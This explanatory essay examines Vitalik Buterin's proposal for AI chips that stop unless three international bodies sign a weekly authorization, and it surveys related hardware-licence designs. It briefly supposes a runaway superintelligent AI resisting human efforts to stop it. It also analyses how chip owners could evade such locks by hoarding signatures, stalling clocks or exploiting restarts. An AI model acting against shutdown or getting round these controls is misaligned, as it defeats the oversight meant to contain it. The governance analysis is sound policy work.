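# AI chips that need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running: a standby global pause

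## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A standby pause on AI is a proposed safety mechanism that would let a few international bodies shut down most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two in an emergency. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed one in *d/acc* (2025), an essay on his website. Data-centre AI chips would carry a small trusted component that let them keep running only if three international bodies had signed a new authorization that week. The bodies would sign every week unless there was an emergency, when they would shut the chips down by withholding their signatures.

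The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay. Buterin did not work out the engineering, and he assumed his readers knew something about chips and cryptography.

### Chips, firmware and keys

Training and running an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and an AI accelerator is a processor that does enormous numbers of them at once. Manufacturers sell the most powerful accelerators for data centres, where operators wire thousands of them together. These industrial-scale AI chips are distinct from the graphics card in a gaming PC or the chip in a laptop. "Compute" means the processing that all such hardware supplies.

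Compute makes a convenient point of control because it is physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset across a border in seconds, and nobody can do that with a rack of chips. Few countries can make the chips, either. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, places the whole supply chain for the most advanced ones in a small number of allied countries, and picks out Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as partners the United States would need. If those few governments agreed to require a lock, every new cutting-edge chip would have one. (Chips already in service are another matter.)

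Every accelerator also runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages it before any of the owner's programs run. The manufacturer writes the firmware and can issue new versions. A rule like "do not run without permission" would be built into the firmware or a separate security component beside it, where the owner could not delete it like an ordinary program.

The chip then needs some way to tell real permission from a forgery, and digital signatures provide it. A signer, meaning a body with the power to authorize, generates two large numbers together, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. To sign a message *m*, it feeds the message and the private key into a formula and gets out a string of digits, the signature *s*:

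*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Anyone who has the public key can then run the matching check:

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

If somebody alters one character of the message, the check fails. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computation, so a person or chip with only the public key can check signatures but not make them.

In Buterin's scheme, the factory would put three public keys into each chip, one for each signer. The signers would each sign a message such as "run during week 31", and the chip would keep running if all three signatures were valid. The message would not name a particular chip, so the same three signatures would work on every chip, and anyone could deliver them, for example by posting them on a public web page.

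### What Buterin proposed, and why

Buterin came to the idea with some reluctance. His general programme, d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), aims to speed up protective technologies such as air filtering, vaccines and computer security. He had not previously called for any specific way of slowing anything down. The objection he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who told him there might be no time for this because human-level AI was perhaps three years away and superintelligence three years after that. So he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and strong AI were potentially five years away. His first answer was legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI. His second was the pause, which he would choose if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability.

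These are its terms:

- The aim is a capability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent, for one to two years, at a critical period.
- Newly produced industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip. Consumer hardware would not.
- The trusted chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received three out of three signatures once a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
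- The signatures would be independent of the device, so that there would be "no practical way" to authorize one machine without authorizing all the others.
- As an optional extra, the chip could demand a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that a statement is true which gives away nothing else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Presumably this would stop the signers from slipping a signature privately to a favoured owner.

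Buterin proposes cutting compute by 90 to 99 percent, leaving between a tenth and a hundredth of it. He thinks a reduction of that size could easily decide whether a runaway superintelligent AI wins or loses a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it. He deliberately stops short of 100 percent because trying to remove the last few percent would mean kill switches in people's laptops and harsh measures against small countries, and he would rather leave that compute running.

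The pause of a year or two is meant to allow time to prepare. Buterin thinks one year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He doesn't support the figure with an estimate, and it is better read as an expression of how much he thinks urgency matters than as a forecast.

Having to get online every week for a signature is annoying, and Buterin counts this as an advantage because it would create pressure against ever extending the scheme to consumer devices. The requirement would inconvenience laptop owners but hardly affect a data centre with a permanent connection.

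The signatures would be device-independent, meaning the same ones would work on every chip, so the signers could not exempt particular chips from a shutdown. This matters to Buterin because he considers militaries the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. A legal shutdown order could include such exemptions, and more could be added later. Inspectors could also use random checks to confirm that the hardware contained the lock. The requirement for a signer without military ties probably comes from the same concern, though Buterin does not say so. He also does not explain why there should be three signers rather than two or seven, or say which bodies he has in mind.

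Governments already regulate AI hardware through export controls, which Buterin describes as based on trusting one's own side and not the other. He also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept a limit on its machines. Buterin considers this risky. If limits are necessary, he would apply them equally to everyone and do the hard work of getting everyone to agree.

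Buterin's example of why to act on hardware rather than AI models is SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have put safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. He had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source AI, but he later thought it was too specific to the AI methods of its time. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had just reached state-of-the-art quality for a reported $6 million, and developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. A cut in compute affects whatever method is current. But the DeepSeek figure also slightly weakens his case, because the cheaper a strong model becomes, the more someone can do with the few percent of compute that a pause leaves running.

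He also expects the capability to place little burden on developers until somebody uses it, which assumes that the weekly signatures arrive reliably.

In an exchange reported by Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, one critic called the proposal naive, arguing that nobody would pause 90 to 99 percent of the world's compute without military enforcement, which was clearly not going to happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said it was less so than other kinds of pause. The key decisions would come before the dangerous period, when the locks were put into the chips. A country that later wanted to defect would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, rather than quietly flip some switches. This is a good answer if the lock holds, but defecting would be easy again if an engineer could remove the lock from an existing chip in an afternoon.

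Buterin wrote that both the liability rules and the pause button "have holes in them" and called them temporary stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today about five years later, and his scheme deliberately exempts laptops. The delay is therefore useful only if the time is put to use, and Buterin wants it used to build defences against an AI that hacks computers, creates a plague, or persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other.

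### The reply to Bernie Sanders

Buterin returned to the idea eleven months later, during a debate about data centres. On 16 December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on their construction, and was likely the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*. Buterin replied on X the next day, listing arguments on both sides. Brenda (2026), in *Vitalik*, reproduces part of the list. In favour of the moratorium, he wrote "slowdown gud" and said it would open a discussion about distinguishing very large clusters from consumer AI hardware. Against it, he wrote that "the more useful thing" was a pause button, which he described, as he had before, as cutting compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at some more critical moment in the future. He also thought developers could easily get around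 a moratorium. His position was more mixed than the headline of Basu (2025), *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*, suggests.

A moratorium on construction would stop new capacity but leave every existing chip running, whereas Buterin's button would let companies build as much as they liked, provided that what they built could be stopped. The restatement that Brenda reproduces also keeps the original's goal but leaves out its mechanism, with no mention of signers or weekly renewal.

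In a further post that Coinlive paraphrases, Buterin also called restricting industrial-grade hardware a practical and non-dystopian way to delay human-level AI, but doubted that campaigns against data centres in densely populated areas would change much by themselves. He put the feasible reduction at 10 to 100 times compared with a world standing still, and at 100 to 10,000 times compared with a future in which chips kept improving.

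In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). By the end of the year, he wanted legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Some who want a pause have shifted their focus to hardware. The Montreal AI researcher Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that stopping AI is possible but requires targeting the chips.

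### Earlier designs

The parts of Buterin's proposal are older than the proposal. He points to earlier ideas for carrying out a pause, such as making owners register their hardware and verifying where it is. Other earlier ideas are more similar to his cryptographic version, and all of them rely on what might be called a heartbeat licence, which is permission to run that lapses after a set time or a set amount of work unless someone renews it.

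*Crypto-fed Computation*, an earlier forum post, describes a basic version of the idea, in which AI chips need a steady supply of cryptographic keys and slow to a small fraction of their speed, or stop, when the supply runs out. The post sketches several ways to do this. In one, the chip has a digital wallet of tokens and must destroy some of them for every batch of computation, so an outside party keeps the chip running by topping up the wallet. The author was unsure how to stop an owner from faking the proof that the tokens had been destroyed. In another, the chip sends a signed request for a certain number of further computations to a separate controller, which grants or withholds permission.

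A third sketch uses no signatures. The manufacturer picks a long random string and a set of secret random numbers, then runs each number together with the string through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The manufacturer permanently stores the string and the results in the chip. To unlock a block of work, someone must supply a number that produces one of the stored results, and each number works only once. The scheme is crude and simple, and it puts a hard limit on how much each chip can ever compute.

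The author admitted to being no expert and expected that better schemes existed. The author wanted the keys to serve as an off-switch, to allow monitoring (whoever supplies the keys knows how many go where), and to give continuing control over large projects. Buterin kept only the off-switch. His proposal uses one signature for the whole world, so whoever publishes it learns nothing about who is using it.

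The CNAS report of January 2024 turned the heartbeat licence into a policy proposal, with the different purpose of enforcing American export controls. The proposed design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module lets the chip run only if its firmware is valid and up to date. Where the rules require an operating licence, the chip also needs a current one, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Each licence is specific to one chip because the issuer must be able to refuse one to a smuggled chip while the chip beside it keeps working. Buterin wanted nobody to have this power. CNAS also noted, before Buterin did, that governments could mandate such features first and leave them unused until a threat appeared.

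The earlier proposal closest to Buterin's scheme is *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes a secure processor next to the accelerator that checks each computation against a set of rules. A multilateral decision would set the rules, which would reach the chips as firmware. As in Buterin's scheme, regular broadcasts to all chips would renew the firmware, and the system could, for example, use a multisignature arrangement, in which an update counts only if several parties have signed it. The design is also meant to work without a central registry of chips.

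But a broadcast that reaches every chip can still treat chips differently. The flexHEG rules could cap the size of a training run, forbid certain kinds of training data, or require an unexpired licence for computations in a certain size range. The same firmware could therefore let one owner work and stop another. The memo lists the greatest possible flexibility for the decision-makers as one of its two essential requirements. Buterin's proposal removes nearly all of that flexibility, because his signers would decide each week only whether all the chips run or none do.

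## A licence that runs out: how a chip stops itself

A heartbeat licence like Buterin's depends on one number stored in the chip, the usage allowance. A valid authorization raises the allowance, running the chip (or the passing of time) lowers it, and the chip works only while the allowance is above zero.

Some more familiar controls resemble an expiring licence but would be of little use in an emergency. An activation key, like those that come with commercial software, unlocks a product once, and the seller can't control it afterwards. A performance cap limits how fast a chip can run. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) explains that American export controls do roughly this by limiting the total processing performance of chips sold to certain regions. But a capped chip can run at its permitted speed indefinitely, so the cap doesn't reduce the computing power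 its owner already has.

An off command, meaning a message that makes a running chip stop, would seem more direct than a licence.

### Why an order to stop might not arrive

The trouble with an off command is that it has to get there. The owner of a chip controls its network cable and can unplug it, or can put the machine inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The sender may not know where the chip is, either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which had located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had matched 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but that leaves 4.5 million without a named corporate owner. (Epoch was looking only for large sites, and a government that searched seriously would find more.)

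With a heartbeat licence, an owner who wants the chip to keep running must keep obtaining new licences. Cutting the cable only blocks the next licence, so the chip stops when the current one expires. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move.

The chip can check a signature without an internet connection, so somebody could carry the licence into an isolated data centre on a storage drive. This is why Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called their 2024 version of the idea "offline licensing".

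The licence would be unnecessary if all the chips were in known buildings with inspectors present. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime like this, in which an operator could cut the power to a whole facility from one point, a simpler method than cryptography. They consider complete shutdown reliable there even when every subtler form of monitoring leaves doubt. The licence is useful for chips outside those buildings, or where nobody wants foreign inspectors permanently on site. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that they compare, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. One of those three, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training runs above a set amount of compute.

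Stopping chips by letting their licences run out has two drawbacks. A chip can't distinguish a withheld licence from a broken cable, so it stops in both cases. It also stops late. If the signers renew a weekly licence on Monday and discover an emergency on Tuesday, the chips will run for another six days, which is a long time in the fast-moving fight Buterin has in mind. A twelve-hour licence would cut the delay to twelve hours at most, but new signatures would have to reach the chips twice a day.

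### Petrie's security blocks

The most detailed circuit for such a licence is in James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each accelerator. Each block would perform a simple job that the chip needs in order to work. One might add numbers, while another might route data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When a block stops doing its job, any computation that passes through it fails.

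Each block has its own allowance, *A*, and goes through the following cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, *A* = 0 and the block's essential logic is off.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number 128 bits long. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner's computer passes them to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence, and the owner returns it to the chip.
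4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
5. If the signature is valid for that nonce, the block adds a fixed amount *L* to its allowance: *A* → *A* + *L*.
6. Each operation that the block performs lowers the allowance by one: *A* → *A* − 1.
7. If *A* reaches 0, the essential logic halts until a new licence arrives.

An owner would normally request the next licence well before the last step.

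The nonce prevents replay. If the authorizer signed a fixed message such as "run", the owner could keep one signature and feed it to the chip every week. A signature on a nonce stops working once the block moves to a new nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one with an existing licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use roughly that many in five years at two licences per block per day. Because each block has its own nonce, a licence for one block also won't work on another, so the circuit would have to change before one signature could work for every chip, as Buterin wants.

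Nothing between the block and the authorizer has to be trustworthy. The controller, the owner's computer and the network handle only random numbers and signatures, and altering either one makes the licence invalid.

Most of each block is circuitry for checking signatures. A compact version of this circuitry takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator, has 80 billion transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the chip's area. With so many blocks, an attacker would have to get past most of them without damaging the logic beside them.

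Sending the nonces also takes little bandwidth. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data each time, though that seems to assume a chip with fewer than a thousand blocks. At 16 bytes a nonce, 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Either amount is trivial for a network, but sending any data out may worry an operator who keeps a data centre disconnected for security. An encrypted secret looks like a random number, so the operator would need some assurance that the chip was sending only nonces.

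Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, in case somebody breaks one of the methods. A block without a random number generator could build its nonces from its serial number and a counter, and 2,000 bits of write-once memory would be enough for daily licences over five years. Another kind would replace public-key signatures with a secret key that the block shares with the authorizer.

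One variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions in the list, and a valid licence consists of the correct bits at those positions. With monthly licences and a few restarts, the authorizer would issue about 100 licences in five years, revealing at most 5,000 of the bits. An eavesdropper who had recorded them all would know about half of any new answer and have to guess the other 25 bits. Guessing them would take around 34 million (2²⁵) attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt a second. The monthly licences would not delay a shutdown, because every block controls something essential and the chip would stop when the blocks with daily licences ran out. But the authorizer needs a separate record for every block that has its own secret, which would be hard to combine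 with one public signature for the whole world.

None of this exists as hardware yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty chip-level mechanisms, classes embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop a chip that its owner is entitled to use.

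### What the licence counts

The RAND scheme has three parts: licences, meters that measure use, and "throttling actions" that take effect when there is no valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reproduces RAND's list of things a meter could count, including time on the clock, time switched on, energy, multiplications, and data moved to and from memory. Many current chips track several of these.

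The choice matters more for a pause than for RAND's original purpose of enforcing export controls. It makes little difference whether a smuggled chip stops this week or next, but a pause is supposed to stop nearly every chip at about the same time.

An earlier design for existing chips, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. Every AI chip can count them, and they track running time closely, so it is simple to write rules about them. A chip may also have several clocks, and comparing them would help reveal tampering. The paper's example licence grants one chip 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre accelerator, that lasts 6.8 days, nearly the week that Buterin proposes.

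The security blocks of 2025 count operations instead, so an idle chip uses up almost none of its allowance. This is fair to owners and suits a regulator who wants to limit the total computation in a training run, but it works badly for a pause. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and an allowance measured in operations runs out that soon only if the chip is busy.

Unused allowance can also pile up. Suppose a chip receives enough allowance each week for a week of work at full load, and its owner uses half. Step 5 adds each new licence to whatever remains, so after a year without a restart the chip would have enough allowance left for 26 weeks at full load. Its owner could keep running it at the usual half load for the first year of a pause, and Buterin's pause lasts only one or two years. This looks easy to fix, since the block could reset the allowance to a fixed maximum with each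 licence instead of adding to it.

Owners could hoard licences in the 2024 design too, by saving the files to use after the authorizer stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator demand a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its old licences, before issuing more.

A licence with an expiry date prevents hoarding, because it expires even if unused. The chip then needs a real-time clock that keeps the correct date even when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues consider this a useful defence against stockpiling, but the clock needs a protected power source and must resist an owner who tries to slow it down, for example by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. A chip that limits use by counting cycles or operations doesn't need to know the date. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents*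 (2026) describes a signed licence with both a compute budget and an expiry date, and the device halts at whichever limit it reaches first.

In this example, a chip receives a one-week licence at noon on Monday, and the signers then withhold the next one. The table shows when the chip would stop under each option, assuming that the clock always ticks at its normal speed and that the meter keeps its reading while the power is off.

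| What the licence counts | Full load all week | Half load throughout | Full load, but switched off for two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Next Monday, noon | Next Monday, noon | Next Monday, noon |
| Clock cycles | Next Monday, noon | Next Monday, noon | Wednesday of the second week, noon |
| Operations | Next Monday, noon | Monday a week later, noon | Wednesday of the second week, noon |

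Only the calendar licence stops the chip at the same moment in all three cases. With either of the other licences, an owner who expected a pause could switch off some chips and save those chips' allowance for later.

Both of Petrie's designs prevent that because the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever the power goes off. A chip switched off on Wednesday would need a new licence to work again on Friday, however much allowance it had left. This helps during a pause but is inconvenient the rest of the time, because each restart requires another request to the authorizer. O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to preserve the count instead. The chip could copy it to permanent memory every hour and use a capacitor, which stores a small amount of charge, to save the final value as the power fails. This would be more convenient, but it would also let an owner put chips aside with allowance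 left on them.

### A full stop or one percent

In Petrie's 2025 design, the essential logic halts when the allowance runs out. RAND's chips would instead slow to 1 percent of their computational performance when the licence expires, according to Ansari. Ansari adds that the scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they already have. So chip makers have experience with hardware that checks a licence before enabling something, although Intel does this to sell features.

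At 1 percent, the chip in the table would do as much in a week as it normally does in an hour and 41 minutes. A model loaded in its memory would stay there, and if everything slowed equally, an answer that used to take ten seconds would take nearly 17 minutes. The operator could presumably still save files, run diagnostics and shut programs down in an orderly way. Under a full stop, the operator would lose any work not already copied off the chip.

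*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* favours throttling over a "kill switch" that stops the entire chip, because some threats do not require a complete halt and a halt disrupts other work on the same system. A uniform drop to 1 percent would still disrupt that work, since a climate simulation on the same chip would become about as useless as the AI model. Sparing the simulation would take a more selective throttle, and O'Gara and colleagues mention restricting a single resource, such as memory transfers.

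The slowdown also limits how deep a pause can go. If *c* is the share of the world's AI compute that has the lock, and *f* is the fraction of normal speed at which a locked chip continues without a licence, then the compute left during a pause is

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *f*

If 95 percent of compute has the lock, a full stop (*f* = 0) leaves 5 percent running, and RAND's fallback (*f* = 0.01) leaves 5.95 percent. The difference is small because most of the compute still running is on chips without locks. If 99 percent has the lock, a full stop leaves 1 percent and the fallback leaves almost 2 percent. RAND's fallback could reach the 99 percent cut at the top of Buterin's range only if every AI chip in the world had a lock.

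The fallback also changes who has the remaining compute. After a full stop, only owners of unlocked chips can compute. With the fallback, owners of locked chips keep 1 percent of their compute, so a company with 100,000 locked accelerators would still have the equivalent of 1,000. If the emergency is a dangerous AI system running in that company's data centre, the system would still have that much compute to run on.

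## One signature for every chip

Most designs for licensing AI chips let the issuer refuse a licence to a particular chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a remote signal that the authorities would switch off for a diverted batch of chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, lists using one licence on thousands of chips as an attack, and recommends giving each chip a unique identity number that is very hard to modify. Buterin's scheme, by contrast, is designed to run every chip in the world on one authorization.

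*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that rules built into chips would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever writes them can't easily use them against one particular actor. But it classes operating licences as "discretionary", because the issuer can aim them at a specific device or owner. Buterin wants a licence that doesn't give the issuer that discretion.

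### What equal treatment requires

Buterin doesn't break down the all-or-nothing rule in *d/acc* any further, but it takes two separate conditions to achieve it:

1. Every locked chip accepts exactly the same signatures.
2. Any signature that one owner can use is available to every other owner.

The first condition concerns the check inside the chip. For any message *m*, signature *s* and pair of chips *i* and *j*, it requires that

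Accept*ᵢ*(*m*, *s*) = Accept*ⱼ*(*m*, *s*)

The check therefore can't depend on a serial number, a nonce or anything else that differs between chips. The message also needs a fixed form that leaves no room for exceptions. If chips could act on "week 214, except in country X", the signers could send every chip the same message and still stop only the chips in one country.

The second condition matters because the signers could keep a signature secret even if it would work on every chip. They could announce a pause, stop publishing signatures, and quietly send the one for week 215 to a single defence ministry. Other owners would struggle to detect this. Petrie and colleagues point out that a licence generally proves that somebody issued it, but that it is technically harder to prove that nobody issued one.

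A scheme is non-discriminating if it meets both conditions. (Whether that is a good thing is a separate matter.)

### Telling a new signature from an old one

To keep owners from replaying old signatures, the chip needs some evidence that a signature is new, a property that engineers call freshness. Birkholz (2023), in *RATS Arch & Terms*, describes three common ways to establish it. The document, also called RFC 9334, is an informational text from the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a formal internet standard. It deals with computers that check each other's condition over a network, but the methods carry over to a chip that checks a signature:

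- With a clock, the signers put a date in the message and the chip compares it with the current time. This works only if the owner can't alter the clock, and in many of today's secure processors the only clock is outside the protected area.
- With a nonce, as in Petrie's security blocks, the signature must be newer than the number that the chip issued.
- With an epoch identifier, a distributor periodically sends everybody the same new label, and a new period begins for each device when the label arrives. Only the distributor needs a clock.

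If a chip issues a nonce, a number for the signers to sign, their signature on it shows that the reply is fresh. But the reply works only on that chip, so the signers can answer one chip and ignore another, which breaks the first condition for equal treatment. A broadcast such as "week 214 is authorized" is the same for every chip, but it doesn't show whether week 214 is the current week or long past, so the chip must have another way to check.

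The same trade-off appears in *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard. The draft describes an "Epoch Bell" that broadcasts signed ticks for any number of devices to use. If the Bell copies one device's nonce into a tick, other devices can't use that tick for their sessions.

Broadcasts are also vulnerable to tampering and delay. Birkholz warns that an attacker who can tamper with epoch identifiers could hold every device in one period forever, "effectively freezing time". Signing the identifiers prevents forgery, but the attacker can still deliver a genuine one late, even over a connection that detects missing and reordered messages. This matters a great deal for a pause because the attacker would be the chip's owner, rather than an intruder or a compromised router as in ordinary networks. The owner controls everything that reaches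 the chip and would want it to stay in week 214 for two years.

### Three hard cases

Buterin's essay doesn't say how the chip would determine which week it is. The three cases below are inferences about how to fill that gap, using details from Petrie's designs. Neither Buterin nor Petrie works through them.

Suppose first that the chip has a calendar clock and accepts the signature for week 214 only while the clock shows week 214. An owner who stops the clock during that week can use the signature indefinitely. The owner can also set the clock back and reuse an old signature, since they are all public. A meter that counts the chip's working cycles is harder to cheat this way, because stopping the ticks that drive the processor also stops the computation. But the meter measures only how long the chip has run, not the date.

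The designers might then replace the calendar with a counter. The chip permanently stores *w*, the highest week number it has accepted. It accepts a signature for week *n* only if *n* > *w*, then sets *w* to *n* and runs for one week's worth of cycles. Birkholz and colleagues recommend that receivers of numbered ticks keep a record like this. The record prevents anyone from using the same signature twice on one chip.

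A chip kept in storage can get around the pause. Suppose the chip last accepted a signature in week 162 and was then stored. The signers publish 52 more signatures, up to week 214, and then begin a pause. The owner takes the chip out and feeds it those 52 signatures, oldest first. Each has a higher week number than the last, so the chip accepts them all and runs at full speed for a year, even if the pause lasts that whole time.

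Chips in regular use can build up the same reserve. If an owner runs a chip for four weeks out of every five and always gives it the oldest signature it will accept, the chip will have 52 unused signatures after five years. A new chip with its counter at zero could use all 214 signatures and run for more than four years. The manufacturer can easily prevent this by setting the counter to the current week at the factory.

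Petrie's 2024 design counters hoarding with a report that the chip has used its old licences. That doesn't help here, because the signers can't refuse to sign for an individual chip.

A more sophisticated counter wouldn't help either. A chip stored without a running clock has the same memory after a year as after a week. If it would accept the signature for week 163 after a week, it would also accept it after a year, because the same circuit with the same memory gets the same input. The only two solutions are to have a clock that keeps running in storage, or to have the chip send out a new random number and wait for a reply that depends on it. The second requires someone to produce the reply, and they might refuse.

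Restarts cause a different problem, because in Petrie's designs the remaining allowance disappears when the power goes off. With the counter, a chip that loses power at noon on Wednesday has already recorded week 214 and won't accept it again, so it stays off until the next signature arrives on Monday. A ten-minute power cut could stop a data centre for five days. The designers could let the chip accept its latest week number again after a restart, but then an owner could restart it every six days and run on week 214 forever.

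A chip that saved its allowance every hour, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, would lose at most an hour to a power cut. Alternatively, the signers could publish each week's permission as eight signatures good for one day each. A chip could then lose part of a day to a power cut and still run until the following Monday. But a chip that never lost power would accumulate a spare day every week, and after a year it could run 52 days into a pause.

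### Repairs to the counter and the clock

Even the simple counter needs memory that the owner can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory isn't good enough, because, as Petrie notes, an owner could copy its contents and load them back later, even if the chip had signed them. Tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore would be much safer. But existing accelerators may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits, and weekly signatures for five years would need about 260, at one bit each. Petrie also warns that writing to such memory may rely on an outside high-voltage source, which an attacker could disable, so the chip should presumably confirm that the bit has changed before it grants any allowance.

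A protected clock would do more, since it handles all three cases. The stored chip comes out of the warehouse with the right date and rejects the old signatures. The restarted chip can reuse this week's signature any number of times without harm, because that signature expires on Monday. The clock doesn't have to be very accurate, as an error of one second a day adds up to about half an hour in five years. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* calls for a real-time clock inside the tamper-detection system, with batteries as one way to keep the protective parts working without outside power.

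The battery is the weak point, because a chip whose battery runs down in the warehouse loses the date. The chip could then stop working permanently, which would be harsh on an owner who did nothing wrong. It could instead take the date from the newest signature it receives, but the owner chooses which signatures it receives, so the stored-chip problem would return. Or an outside body could reset the clock. Birkholz describes a hybrid of this kind for trustworthy clocks that don't agree, where an exchange of nonces establishes the difference and the devices use timestamps from then on. The outside body could refuse to reset a chip's clock, but this would affect only chips whose batteries had failed.

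### One signature over everybody's nonces

Nonces might be compatible with equal treatment if the signers had to answer all of them at once. Neither Buterin nor Petrie proposes this, but it uses standard cryptography. Each chip issues a nonce, and its owner adds the nonce to a public list. A computer then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains. The signers sign that value along with the week number. Each owner gives the chip the signature and the few intermediate hashes that connect its nonce to the signed value.

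With 20 million chips, pairing takes 25 rounds, so each chip needs 25 hashes, or 800 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The signers can sign the whole list or none of it. A stored chip can't build up a reserve of licences, because it moves to a new nonce after each licence it accepts, and no earlier list contains that nonce.

Whoever compiles the list of nonces could leave a chip out. Letting anyone add entries would prevent this, but a vandal could then add trillions of random numbers. Requiring proof that each nonce came from a real chip would stop the vandal, but a normal proof reveals which chip it was. Birkholz mentions Direct Anonymous Attestation, which would fit well here because it lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. Restarts remain awkward, since a chip that has lost its allowance must wait for the next list.

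Another approach keeps individual requests but hides their contents from the signer. With RSA, a common signature method, the signature on a nonce *m* is *m*ᵈ mod *N*, where *d* is the signer's secret and *N* and a matching number *e* are public. The owner picks a random number *r* and sends *m* × *r*ᵉ. The signer raises this to the power *d* and returns *m*ᵈ × *r*. The owner divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a nonce the signer has never seen.

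This "blinding" hides the nonce but not necessarily the person asking. Petrie and colleagues identify the loophole in a related setting, where chips would anonymously contact a trusted landmark to check their location. The authority could refuse to answer any request that didn't identify its sender. Signers could do the same with blinded nonces, but they would have to demand identification openly, so owners would at least find out that the signers had begun to discriminate.

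### Publishing on a blockchain

Buterin's optional extra, a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, would help with the second condition for equal treatment. If the defence ministry's chips won't accept the week 215 signature until it is on a public ledger, everybody else can copy it from there. Presumably Buterin suggests a zero-knowledge proof because such proofs can be short and quick to check, even when they cover a long stretch of blockchain. Their ability to hide information isn't needed here, because the signature isn't secret.

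Publication doesn't by itself solve the problem of old signatures. Abadi, Ciampi and colleagues, in *Timed Signatures and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, distinguish backdating, which makes a signature look older than it is, from postdating, which makes it look newer. A blockchain entry is good evidence against backdating, because the signature must have existed by the time of the entry. But the owner of a stored chip wants to postdate. The owner can prove that all 52 old signatures were on the blockchain, and the chip can't tell from this proof whether they are recent.

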